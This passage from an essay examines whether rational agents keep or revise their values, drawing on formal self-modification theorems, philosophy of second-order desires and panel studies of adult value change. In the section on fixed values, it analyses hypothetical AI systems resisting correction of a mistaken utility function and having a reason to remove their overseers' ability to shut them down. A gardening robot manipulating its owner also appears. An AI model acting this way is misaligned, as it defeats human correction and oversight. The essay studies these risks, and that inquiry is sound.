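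Both halves matter when the agent compares the old policy with the new one. The first half made the score for the current move the same in both cases. If the agent received an extra 0.1 of utility for having changed, the new policy would be worth 5.22 + 0.1 = 5.32, and the agent would adopt it despite playing worse afterwards. A goal about one's own goals could justify a change in this way.

The second half ensures that the chances of the two openings don't depend on which policy the agent adopts. If opponents could inspect the agent's policy and always played the familiar opening against the new policy, the new policy would be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.40, so the agent should again change. The AI that became vengeful to deter a thief is an exception of this kind.

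Everitt and colleagues call the assumption about the environment mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the environment cannot detect what happens inside the agent. This condition may hold for a program on an isolated computer, but it holds less well for people, because others can often tell what someone values and treat them accordingly.

The assumption about utility helps designers. Because of Theorem 16, they don't need to discourage dangerous modifications by making the agent dislike every change to itself, which might also lead it to refuse useful changes, such as faster code.

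### What the theorem adds

Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in 2012. He assumed that the environment could neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent would change its policy only if the new one was strictly better. Under these assumptions, he proved that the agent would never change its policy. He justified the second assumption by arguing that an agent has no reason to put effort into modifying itself for no gain.

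Hibbard's result depends heavily on that assumption. In effect, he proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but this is also true of the ignorant agent, which is indifferent to modification and so loses nothing by staying the same. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, and show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Their result therefore distinguishes the realistic agent from the ignorant one, which is the difference that matters for safety.

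Even so, Theorem 16 is nearly true by definition. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the utility it can realistically expect according to *u*<sub>1</sub>, and they define a realistic agent as one that maximises this. They call its good performance "nearly tautological". The theorem's main contribution is to show that an ideal agent's values can't drift through a series of changes that each seem harmless.

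The theorems can't show that a rational agent ought to judge the future by its current utility function, because the definition of a realistic agent already includes that rule. The hedonistic and realistic agents closely match the two standards in the LessWrong question. The theorems prove what follows from each standard, but they don't show which one is rational. Charlie, the depressed man who refuses a cure, reasons like a realistic agent, and anyone who thinks he is making a mistake won't change their mind on learning that such agents keep their values.

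### How much applies to people

People depart from the model in several ways. First, they lack a fixed utility function. A man might want on Monday to go running on Friday, but want to sleep when Friday comes. He has no single current utility function by which to judge a change in his values, so telling him to preserve his present values doesn't tell him which preference to keep.

People also have several goals at once. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the related argument that AI systems will try to preserve themselves, since what serves one of an agent's goals need not serve all of them together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise objects that such arguments assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas real agents have to make trade-offs.

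The same objection applies to keeping one's goals. Suppose a woman wants to win chess tournaments and to be close to her children. Her wish to win gives her a reason to keep that wish. But if she can't stop herself from practising every weekend, her two wishes together may give her a stronger reason to care less about winning. She could benefit from this change because she acts on her values imperfectly. An ideal agent would never need to make it, because it would already divide its time in the best way given how much it valued each goal.

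In a similar example, also from LessWrong, someone who wants to become a diplomat finds papers on foreign policy extremely boring. An ideal agent would read them anyway if they were useful enough. A person will probably read more of them after learning to enjoy them for their own sake, just as a child who loves books will probably read more than one who gets $5 for each book. The risk is that the new interest may compete with the original goal if the papers stop being useful. But the would-be diplomat can still have good reason to develop that interest, even when judging only by present values.

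Self-modification can also be more dangerous for imperfect agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the guarantee in Theorem 16 fails for agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future at the wrong rate. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially. For example, if each of 20 changes left an agent able to achieve 95 per cent of what it could before, judged by its original values, it would end up able to achieve 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, of what it could at the start.

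A person's values could drift in a similar way. A man might take a well-paid job for two years and come to care slightly more about money. He might then take a duller, better-paid job that he would once have refused, and so on. He might approve of each step as he takes it, even though the end result would have appalled him at the start. Theorem 16 rules this out only for an agent that perfectly foresees the effects of its choices.

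People also cannot modify themselves at will. Everitt and colleagues reasoned that the theorem would still apply to less capable agents, which would just have fewer opportunities to modify themselves. This is fair for changes that people choose, but the theorem covers only what an agent does to itself, and many changes in human values are unchosen. For example, someone may lose all taste for company after a bereavement.

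But some people knowingly choose to change their values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, but who doesn't now especially care about that future child or even like children. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another individual that way, or may want the experience and social role of being a parent, which requires the change in values. If so, the decision is one of the exceptions the argument allows. But if some present value could always explain a change, the claim that people judge changes by their present values becomes hard to test.

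### The cost of fixed values

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent's tendency to keep its values is a fault when those values are wrong. If designers make a mistake in the original utility function and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system gets utility for every patient it discharges. The staff find that it sends people home too early, so they try to make it count only patients who stay well. The correction would lead to fewer discharges, and so to less utility by the system's current function, which gives the system a reason to prevent it. Omohundro's chess robot would likewise resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

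Giving the agent a method for learning better values may not help. If learning works by changing the original utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring its environment when exploration lowers its expected utility, even though its designers wanted it to explore to avoid getting stuck with a false picture of the world.

The designers may still have some power over such an agent. By Omohundro's reasoning, the hospital system should accept the correction if it is convinced that the staff will otherwise switch it off, since a corrected system would at least discharge some patients. But this works only as long as the staff can switch it off, and the system would have a reason to take that ability away.

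The person who replied on LessWrong thought that anything without a changeable utility function was dangerous. This is true of a powerful agent with a mistaken function, because the argument for goal preservation applies equally to good and bad values. If someone had tricked Gandhi into taking the murder pill, he would then refuse an antidote for the same reason he had earlier refused the pill.

But an agent with changeable values isn't necessarily safer. The hedonistic agent is the most willing of the three to rewrite its utility function, and Everitt and colleagues regard it as the most dangerous. The ignorant agent has no objection to change and might adopt any values. Values that are hard to change can also protect other people, as Gandhi's opposition to murder does.

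Designers would want an agent that accepts their corrections but refuses the arsonist's suggestion, so it would have to distinguish good ways of changing from bad ones. Under a modification-independent utility function, having accepted a correction cannot itself add to the agent's utility. One way to build such an agent would therefore be to give up the first half of the assumption and let its utility depend on how its values change.

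## Evaluation that includes its own revision

The third premise of the five-step reply in *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* is that "our utility function is part of the image". This makes most sense if the image is a future that someone pictures. A woman considering a move from a city to a village imagines the fields and the quiet, but she also imagines herself there, either enjoying them or missing her friends. Her imagined self has values too, and she can approve or disapprove of them. She might like the idea of caring less about money and hate the idea of no longer caring about her friends.

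People often take their future values into account without evaluating them. If the woman expects to find the village boring, she can predict that she will be unhappy there, just as she could if she expected a damp cottage. She evaluates her future values only if she cares which ones she has, apart from how pleasant they will make her life.

The fourth premise is that the evaluation function includes a clause for revising itself. The writer's only evidence is that "we like images that move", which is a claim about what people enjoy looking at. A man may prefer films to photographs and still have the same favourite film he had at twelve. Wanting one's own values to change is a different desire, and some of what philosophers and economists have written about it does not involve any change in values.

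### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, can have desires about their own desires. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, gives the example of Sharon, who enjoys smoking medical marijuana but thinks she would be a better mother if she gave it up. She has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire to be rid of that desire.

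A second-order desire can be a wish to have a desire without acting on it. In an example of Frankfurt's described in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a psychologist who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for drugs in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take any. If someone also wants the desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He calls a creature without second-order volitions, such as a very young child, a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

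Frankfurt's account supports the third premise better than the fourth. People evaluate their own wants, but they don't always want to revise them. Gandhi presumably wants to go on not wanting to murder anyone, and this is as much a second-order desire as Sharon's.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt had not explained why second-order desires have special authority. If Sharon's desire to smoke needs the approval of a second-order desire, the second-order desire would seem to need the approval of a third-order one, and so on without end. A commenter on LessWrong raised the same difficulty about a "meta-utility function" that specifies what an agent wants to want, since one can ask whether the agent would ever want to change the meta-function.

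Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because a person who refuses to ask a further question hasn't answered it. In 1988 Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice and got the same total could add it again, but can reasonably stop if they have no reason to expect a different result. Similarly, Sharon can stop when she finds no conflict or doubt about what she wants to want. In 1992 he added that she only needs to be satisfied, meaning that she has no tendency to change her state of mind. Satisfaction is not another desire, so she doesn't need a higher desire to endorse it.

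The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks. Getting the same total twice is evidence that the total is right, because a person is unlikely to make the same slip both times. But a man who grew up being told that ambition is shameful may feel ashamed of his ambition every time he reflects on it, because the same upbringing shapes each reflection. Satisfaction does stop the regress, but Peeters considers it too weak, partly because Frankfurt had described being a person as something active. It is also too easy to produce, since Gandhi's pill could leave him satisfied with wanting to murder people.

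The lower level can prevail in a conflict with the higher one. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich on John, a smoker who wishes he did not want to smoke. If John's preference for smoking is stronger than his wish not to want to smoke, he may gradually stop wishing he were different. His attitudes will then agree, although he still smokes.

The regress is a problem for the authority of second-order desires, not for their existence. Sharon can want to be rid of her craving without having an opinion about whether she should want that.

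### Valuing as desiring to desire

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009), which the philosopher David Lewis first presented in 1989, defines a value as anything of the right kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. On his account, to value something is to have a second-order desire, a desire to desire it. Sharon therefore desires marijuana but does not value it. This fits the common view that an addict's cravings are not a guide to what the addict cares about.

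Lewis acknowledged that his definition raises questions, including who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Both questions matter in Gandhi's case. After taking the pill, he might want to murder people and be glad that he wanted to, so he would desire to desire murder. For murder not to count as one of his values, the ideal conditions would have to exclude the effects of the pill.

*Desiring to Desire*, by Pigden, traces the idea back to Bertrand Russell, who suggested in 1897 that the good is what we desire to desire. G. E. Moore objected that someone can understand the question "Is what we desire to desire good?" and still wonder about the answer. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", he thought, the answer would be obvious. Pigden explains that Lewis could propose such a theory despite this argument because philosophers had come to doubt its assumptions, such as that people who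 understand two phrases can always tell on reflection whether they mean the same. But Pigden thinks a more modest version of Moore's argument refutes Lewis.

People do have the doubt Moore described, whether or not he refuted the definition. Sharon might wonder whether it would be good to lose her desire to smoke, or whether she has merely absorbed her neighbours' disapproval. Her second-order desire gives her a reason to change, but she can still ask whether that reason is a good one.

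### Preferring a preference

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives one kind of second-order attitude an exact mathematical form. In this model, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one held it. The value of choosing an option *x* from a menu *A* is

*V*(*x*, *A*) = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(*A*)).

The function *v* scores options by the preference the person thinks they should ideally have. The other term, *r*(*A*), is a menu option that the person compares with their choice.

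Suppose an alcoholic choosing between coffee and beer thinks that he should ideally prefer coffee, so that *v* gives coffee 1 and beer 0. If he compares his choice with beer, choosing coffee scores 1 − 0 = 1 and choosing beer scores 0, so he can be proud of choosing well but has no reason to feel guilty about choosing badly. If he compares his choice with coffee, coffee scores 0 and beer scores −1, so he can feel guilt but not pride. When coffee is the only drink available, his choice and the comparison are the same, and the score is 0. If he always compares his choice with the best option, he gains nothing from having a choice, so he may prefer a café that doesn't serve alcohol, even if he would probably order coffee anyway.

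The score also depends on what the person gives up. Suppose a woman expects herself to be selfish, and is proud to choose £5 each for herself and a stranger over £8 for herself and £1 for the stranger. A third option that gives her £9 and the stranger £6 would plainly be the best, but she may feel no pride in choosing it, because she sacrifices neither her own interest nor the stranger's. Ji concludes that the best act of choosing is sometimes possible only when the best outcome is unavailable.

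The model does not yet cover wanting to have different desires. Ji distinguishes this from other wants with the example of Amy, who finds the dishes unwashed. She may be upset that they are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he dislikes washing up even when he does it willingly. Only the last complaint is about his desires. Sharon's wish resembles it, since she wants to be free of the craving and not merely to act as though she were. The model also assumes that the person's ideal, *v*, stays the same, so it can represent approval or disapproval of a preference but not a revision of the ideal behind that judgment.

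### Acquiring a taste without changing one's values

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. He took this to be a change in the man himself. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that his tastes could stay the same. In their theory, people don't want music as such. They want a commodity called music appreciation, and they produce it from their time and skill:

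*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*),

where *M* is the amount of appreciation, *t* is the time spent listening and *S* is the listener's skill. Stigler and Becker call such skill consumption capital, because a person builds it up by consuming music, much as a firm builds up machinery by investing. The more skilled the listener is, the more appreciation each extra hour produces.

Suppose an hour of pop always gives a woman 2 units of appreciation. An hour of jazz gives her 1 unit at first, but 4 once she has spent an hour listening to it. If she has two hours, pop gives her 2 + 2 = 4 and jazz gives her 1 + 4 = 5. One hour of each gives her 3, whichever comes first. She should therefore spend both hours on jazz, although she will enjoy the first hour less than an hour of pop.

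Her choice depends on how much time she has left and how much she cares about her future. With only one hour left, she should choose pop. If she counts the second hour at 40 per cent of its full value, two hours of pop are worth 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 and two hours of jazz are worth 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6, so pop is still better. Stigler and Becker similarly predicted that people would have less reason to invest in their musical skill as they got older, because they would have fewer years to benefit from it.

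After an hour, the woman prefers jazz to pop, but her utility function has not changed. She always assigned 1 unit to an unskilled hour of jazz and 4 to a skilled one, and she acquired the taste because doing so gave her more utility by that same function. The example is therefore consistent with the argument that rational agents preserve their goals. A person who seems to be revising her values may only be getting better at something she already valued.

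The calculation works because Stigler and Becker assume that 4 units of jazz appreciation and 2 units of pop appreciation are amounts of the same thing. If listening to jazz gave the woman a new utility function, there would be no fixed way to compare its numbers with the old ones, and the 4 could as well be 1 or 400. The assumption is reasonable here because experienced listeners notice things in jazz that beginners miss, and she can remember how much she enjoyed each kind of music.

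Stigler and Becker's approach is less reasonable for Gandhi. It could describe the pill as giving him the skill of appreciating murder, so that he would get 4 units from it instead of −100. If appreciation were all he wanted, he should take the pill. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die, however much he would appreciate it. The approach explains only changes that bring a person more of something they already want.

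### Learning what one valued all along

A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that someone's goals in practice might be an imperfect approximation of a utility function they don't fully know. They could then have reason to update their goals on learning more about the true function. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey had proposed a mathematical version of this idea for artificial agents in 2011, under the name of value learning. The agent has several candidate utility functions, *U*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> and so on. It scores a history *h* by averaging the candidates' scores, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one given that history:

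*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*U*<sub>*i*</sub> | *h*) × *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*), summed over all *i*.

Suppose a robot gardener doesn't know whether its owner wants vegetables or flowers, and thinks vegetables are 70 per cent likely. Each candidate function gives 1 to the right kind of garden and 0 to the wrong kind, so a vegetable garden scores 0.7 and a flower garden 0.3. Then the robot sees its owner dig up the cabbages to plant roses, and it lowers the probability of vegetables to 10 per cent. A flower garden now scores 0.9, so the robot starts growing flowers.

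The robot's apparent change of values did not change *u*, which already had a score for every possible history. Even before the robot saw the roses, *u* gave 0.9 to any history in which the owner planted them and the robot went on to grow flowers. A value learner is therefore equivalent to an agent with one fixed utility function. Unlike an agent that learns by replacing its function, it has no reason to stop itself from learning, because its function already takes the evidence into account. But it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to change how it interprets that evidence.

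Some human changes are like this. A man may discover during his first year as a barrister that he hates arguing with people, and realise that he always has. He was wrong about what he wanted, and his values have not changed. The woman who came to like jazz was not wrong when she found it dull, since it gave her only 1 unit then. But people who change their values often say afterwards that they have found out what they always wanted, and they may say it sincerely whether or not it is true.

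An agent that learns its values from someone can also influence that person. A gardening robot, for example, might find that its owner likes any garden when drunk. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. The robot would then judge next summer's garden by what its owner wants this summer, so it would gain nothing by getting them drunk. But it would also ignore legitimate changes in the owner's values. If the owner read about butterflies over the winter and came to love wild gardens, the robot would keep mowing the lawn. Hibbard also discusses systems that adapt as humanity's values evolve, which requires a way to distinguish legitimate changes from manipulation.

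### Bradley's three models

The philosopher Richard Bradley (2008) examines Stigler and Becker's view of tastes in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. He compares three ways of explaining why someone's preferences have changed, which differ in what they allow to vary.

Suppose a woman chooses between a picnic and a museum. The museum is worth 6 to her in any weather. The picnic is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of dry weather, so the picnic's expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and she prefers it. An hour later she prefers the museum. Each of Bradley's models allows a different explanation of this change.

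| Model | What may change | What might have happened | Value of the picnic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Her information | A forecast lowers the chance of dry weather to 50 per cent | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Her information and her prior beliefs | She becomes more pessimistic about the weather without learning a new fact, and puts the chance at 50 per cent | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
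| Generalised conditioning | Her information, her prior beliefs and her fundamental desires | She loses her taste for picnics, so that a dry one is worth only 5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

Only the change in the last row is a value change. Someone who saw her set off for the museum couldn't tell whether her beliefs or her values had changed, but they could find out more by promising her dry weather. If only her beliefs had changed, she would prefer the picnic again, because it would be worth 10 to her. If she had lost her taste for picnics, a dry picnic would be worth only 5 to her and she would still choose the museum.

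A determined defender of fixed tastes could say that even then she had only learned that picnics of this exact kind bore her on days like this one. Strohmaier and Messerli report a reply from the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List. One can describe every change in preference as learning if one divides the options finely enough, but the person must then have started out with beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of options. The theory can therefore keep tastes fixed only by assuming that people have far more beliefs and preferences than anyone seems to have.

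### A clause about revision

In all of the fixed-function cases, the agent's own modifications have no value in themselves. That is half of modification independence, the assumption behind the theorem that an ideal agent will keep choosing well by its original utility function. A revision clause in the strict sense breaks it. In the simplest form, the agent's utility is

*u*(*w*, *c*) = *v*(*w*) + *b*(*c*).

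Here *w* is how the world turns out, and *c* describes how the agent's values have changed and what caused the change. The clause, *b*, gives a positive score to changes the agent welcomes, a negative score to changes it objects to, and 0 if its values haven't changed.

Suppose an ambitious man would like to be more generous. If he keeps his values, his life will be worth 6 by his ordinary wants, such as having money and a good job. If he becomes more generous, he will give away money he now wants, and his life will be worth only 5 by the same wants. Without a revision clause, he should stay as he is. But if he assigns a value of 2 to becoming more generous through his own reflection, the total is 5 + 2 = 7, and he should change. He might also assign −4 to being made more generous by a fraudster's hypnosis. Even if that change had the same effect on the rest of his life, it would be worth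 5 − 4 = 1, so he should refuse it.

The man still judges the future by his present utility function, but he won't necessarily want to keep it, because the function now assigns value to some changes to itself. The paperclip AI, by contrast, adopted a desire for revenge only to get more paperclips.

The simplest revision clause would favour every change. The murder pill is not a decisive objection to it, because if Gandhi gives 1 to any change and −1,000 to the murders he would commit, he will still refuse the pill. A better objection is that he could satisfy the clause with trivial changes. If he arranged to prefer tea on even days and coffee on odd ones, he would gain 30 units in a month without changing in any way that matters. People who say they want to grow care about what the change is and how it comes about.

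A revision clause can also apply to itself, which avoids the need for an endless series of clauses, each governing changes to the one below. For example, a club may have a rule that two-thirds of its members must approve any change to the rules, including that one, so it needs no second rulebook for changing the first. Similarly, *b* can give a score to replacing *b* as well as to becoming generous.

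Such a clause can still lead to changes its owner would not have wanted. Suppose a club has 100 members, and 67 of them vote to let a simple majority change the rules in future. The next year, 51 members vote to stop the club giving money to charity, which the other 49 oppose. Some of those 49 probably voted for the first change, and might not have if they had foreseen the second. A person thinking of relaxing their standards for changing their values has to consider both whether they want looser standards and what else they would then come to want.

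### Whether a function one wants to change is one's own

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the question rested on a confusion: "if you want to change it, it's not your actual utility function." On this view, a utility function represents everything an agent wants, so an agent that wants to change the function must not want what the function represents.

This doesn't follow, because an agent can want to change its utility function for the sake of what the function represents. The paperclip AI wanted to become vengeful precisely because its function scored only paperclips. The ambitious man wants to become more generous because his present function gives that change a score of 2. In both cases, the agent's own function gives a higher score to replacing that function than to keeping it.

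The objection is more plausible in Sharon's case. If, overall, she wants to be rid of her craving, it is reasonable to say that the craving was never part of her utility function, and that losing it would remove an obstacle without changing her values. But this applies to only one kind of conflict within a person. It can't establish that values never change, because many changes begin without the person wanting them.

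An outgoing person may lose all taste for company after learning that someone they loved has died. They had not foreseen the change, so they can't have wanted it. A defender could say that their function was always conditional, so that company was good for them unless they were bereaved. One can describe any change this way, as a fixed function that gives different scores before and after some event, but the description may have false consequences. If Gandhi's function had always scored murder as bad before he takes the pill and good afterwards, he would have no objection to taking it, because his later murders would be good by that function. He refuses because he judges those murders by the values he has now. Similarly, if the outgoing person would have hoped beforehand to go on enjoying their friends' company even after a bereavement, their values were not conditional, and the news has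 changed them.

People can also foresee a change and oppose it. A man who needs strong painkillers after an operation knows that they may leave him craving more, so he asks his wife to lock them away. If the craving comes anyway, he may for a time want the pills more than recovery. He never wanted his function to change, so the objection gives no reason to deny that the function was his.

The function a person uses to approve or reject changes can itself change, which counts against the remaining defence, that this function is the person's actual one and stays fixed. Suppose a woman grows up believing that she should change her religious opinions only if the elders of her church agree. At university she gradually comes to trust her own judgment instead, and the elders are appalled. She has changed her standard for changing her mind in a way that the old standard prohibited. Perhaps she had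 a still higher standard that approved of this, if she had always cared more about the truth than about the elders. Otherwise, the only reason to suppose she had one is that the theory requires it.

### New values for new situations

Nora Ammann argues in *1. Premise one* (2023) that people sometimes have to form new values. People have limited minds and don't begin life with a complete picture of everything they might encounter, so they come across situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. They need an attitude to deal with such a situation, and Ammann argues that acquiring one must involve a change in values. For example, new methods of contraception raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women, and changed people's attitudes.

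But the new attitudes may derive from old values. Someone who knows how to multiply doesn't need a new rule for two numbers she has never multiplied. In the same way, a mother who has always wanted her daughters to be free to choose their own lives can welcome a new contraceptive as soon as she hears what it does. Strohmaier and Messerli mention the possibility that the brain stores a procedure for generating preferences instead of storing each one. If it does, "must" is too strong, because a limited mind could have an attitude ready for situations it has never imagined.

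Ammann answers that this kind of reply can explain any change in values. If a man called Garry comes to love poetry, we can say that he always wanted pleasure and has discovered that poetry provides it. We could have said the same about jazz or gardening, so the supposed desire for pleasure doesn't help us predict what he will come to love. This is a good objection to a vague appeal to pleasure, but a weaker one to Stigler and Becker, whose theory does make predictions. For instance, they expected a tax to reduce addicts' use of heroin only a little, but to have a relatively large effect on a habit that builds up a useful skill.

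Ammann's test for a genuine change in values is whether it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace. The test is too easy to pass as it stands. Someone who prefers the left-hand lottery ticket because it won would have preferred the right-hand one if that had won, but their values would be the same either way. The pacifist and the believer in a strong state may likewise both hate violence and disagree only about how to prevent it.

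The test works better when the information is held fixed. Ammann describes Clara, who used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, but later decided that it also ruled out misleading people with true ones. Suppose another woman began with the same values, learned the same facts and reflected just as carefully, but decided that honesty ruled out only knowingly saying false things. If nothing in their earlier values favoured either answer, each has added something to her values. But if Clara had cared all along about not deceiving people, she has only worked out what that involves. An agent in an ontological crisis faces the same choice when several translations of its old concepts are equally good.

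It is unclear how often people face such choices. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue between Ammann and another writer, Ammann guesses that they are fairly common but says this would be hard to establish. Ammann also suggests that every change in belief is a change in values, though often one too small to show in behaviour. That seems wrong for ordinary cases. A commuter who learns that the 8.15 train now leaves at 8.20 will want to arrive at the station five minutes later, but won't want anything new for its own sake.

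Even when people have to form new values, they may not want to. A man whose dying father has left no instructions may have to decide for the first time how much a few more weeks of life are worth. He may form a value he didn't have before and still wish that nobody had asked him to decide.

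## How people's values change and whether they want them to

The fourth premise of the LessWrong reply is that revising one's values is normal for people and is a clause of the evaluation function itself. Psychologists and sociologists have collected a good deal of evidence on how much people's values change, but less on whether people want them to. Little of this evidence measures fundamental preferences directly. For example, researchers often ask people how important security is to them. A man may rate it higher after a burglary because he has learned that his street is dangerous, without wanting anything new for its own sake.

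### How much values change in adulthood

Many studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition, achievement, hedonism and benevolence. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years and measured nine of the ten. For each value, they calculated a correlation showing how far people kept their positions relative to one another, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position. The average over the 12 years was 0.44.

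The average correlation was 0.44 after 12 years, but it was already as low as 0.53 after one year. People's values are unlikely to have changed so much in one year and so little in the next 11, so passing moods and careless answers probably explain most of the first year's drop from a perfect correlation of 1. If they explain all of it, the correlation over 12 years without this noise would be about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. This is a rough estimate, since some people do change within a year, but it suggests that most people's values changed only moderately.

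Young people's values changed most. Leijen and colleagues also found that people's rankings of the nine values at the start and end of the study correlated at an average of 0.48 for Millennials, the youngest generation, and 0.64 for baby boomers. At the start, Millennials rated stimulation (excitement and novelty) about 0.98 points higher than the oldest generation did, on a seven-point scale and relative to their other values. The estimated trends imply that this gap had shrunk to about 0.33 points by the end, so much of it seems to have come from age rather than generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 10,860 people from the same panel, including those who had missed some surveys, and also found more change among younger adults.

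In an even longer German study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. Their average rating of values such as social order and respect for tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Their openness to change fell slightly in their thirties and then returned to its earlier level. People's answers mostly went up and down without moving steadily in one direction. More than 40 per cent of the variation in ratings came from the same people answering differently at different times, while differences in their long-term trends explained only about 3 to 6 per cent.

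The values that people care about most seem to change least. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits such as sociability. But values were usually more stable the more important they were to the person. For wealth, the correlation was 0.92 at the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 at the 20th. At the 80th percentile, values were on average about as stable as traits. Benevolence and security were exceptions, possibly because nearly everyone feels some pressure to act on them.

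### Lasting changes and passing ones

Two surveys cannot show whether someone who gave a different answer the second time had really changed. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three. They compared two models of how a person's answer, *y*, develops from one interview to the next. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

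*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>.

In the settled dispositions model, the person always returns to the same baseline, *U*:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U* + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>.

In both models, *v*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for whatever influences the person at the time. Suppose a woman answers 2 in the first interview and 4 in the second. If she is updating, the best guess for her third answer is 4, because whatever changed her answer has had a lasting effect. If her disposition is settled, the best guess is 3, the average of her two answers. Kiley and Vaisey combined the models by estimating how much weight, *φ*, the second answer should get in predicting the third. A *φ* of 0.5 means people are settled, and a *φ* near 1 means their changes last.

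They applied this method to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. For about 40 per cent of the questions, they found no evidence of updating. Most estimates of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6. If *φ* is 0.55 and we ignore other adjustments, the prediction for the woman is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 2 = 3.1.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. Since 147 did, Kiley and Vaisey concluded that about 18 people had changed their minds for good. This estimate is probably too low, because the figure of 129 assumes that nobody had. If 37 people had changed for good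 and half of the other 220 happened to repeat their new answer, the total would be 37 + 110 = 147. But even 37 people are less than 2 per cent of the sample.

Lasting change was more common on some subjects than others. There was evidence of it on all six questions about gay rights, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. There was also evidence of it for churchgoing and party membership, which other people help to keep up. On a few questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed any lasting change.

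These questions measure attitudes and behaviour, which can change even when values don't. Someone who has always cared about fairness may come to support gay marriage because they have changed their mind about what fairness requires. The method can also miss value change, because it does not count a shift that affects everyone equally, and inconsistent answers make people look more settled than they are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) adds that the evidence for stability comes from short panel studies, whereas longer ones have found changes after major life transitions.

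It can be common for people to change some of their values even if they rarely change any particular one. For example, if on each of 100 questions 1 per cent of people make a lasting change of view in any two years, and the changes are independent, the chance that someone keeps all 100 views over that period is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent of people would change at least one.

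### Expecting to stay the same

People may underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of the ten Schwartz values. Some then gave the ratings they thought they would have given ten years earlier, and others predicted their ratings ten years ahead. If people predicted correctly, 30-year-olds should expect about as much change as 40-year-olds remember. They expected less, and so did people of other ages. The standardised effect was −0.46 for values and −0.14 for personality traits. The effect for values was smaller in people over 50 but still present.

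Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had compared people's predictions with their memories, not with actual change. The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality by using a separate survey that tested people twice, about nine years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities. People's predictions implied a higher agreement of 0.65. The researchers had no such comparison for values.

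Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, measured all three in the same people, following 155 students for a year and another 203 for the four months around graduation. Averaged over measures of personality, values and general knowledge, the students underestimated their future change by 0.72 standard deviations and their past change by 0.51.

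But measures of actual change can also include shifts in people's ratings when their values haven't changed. Suppose a woman's respect for tradition stays the same, but her rating of it varies between 5 and 7 depending on her mood. If asked to predict her rating a year from now, she will probably repeat the one she just gave. A year later she may give a different one and seem to have underestimated how much she would change. Some of the 0.72 is probably due to this kind of variation.

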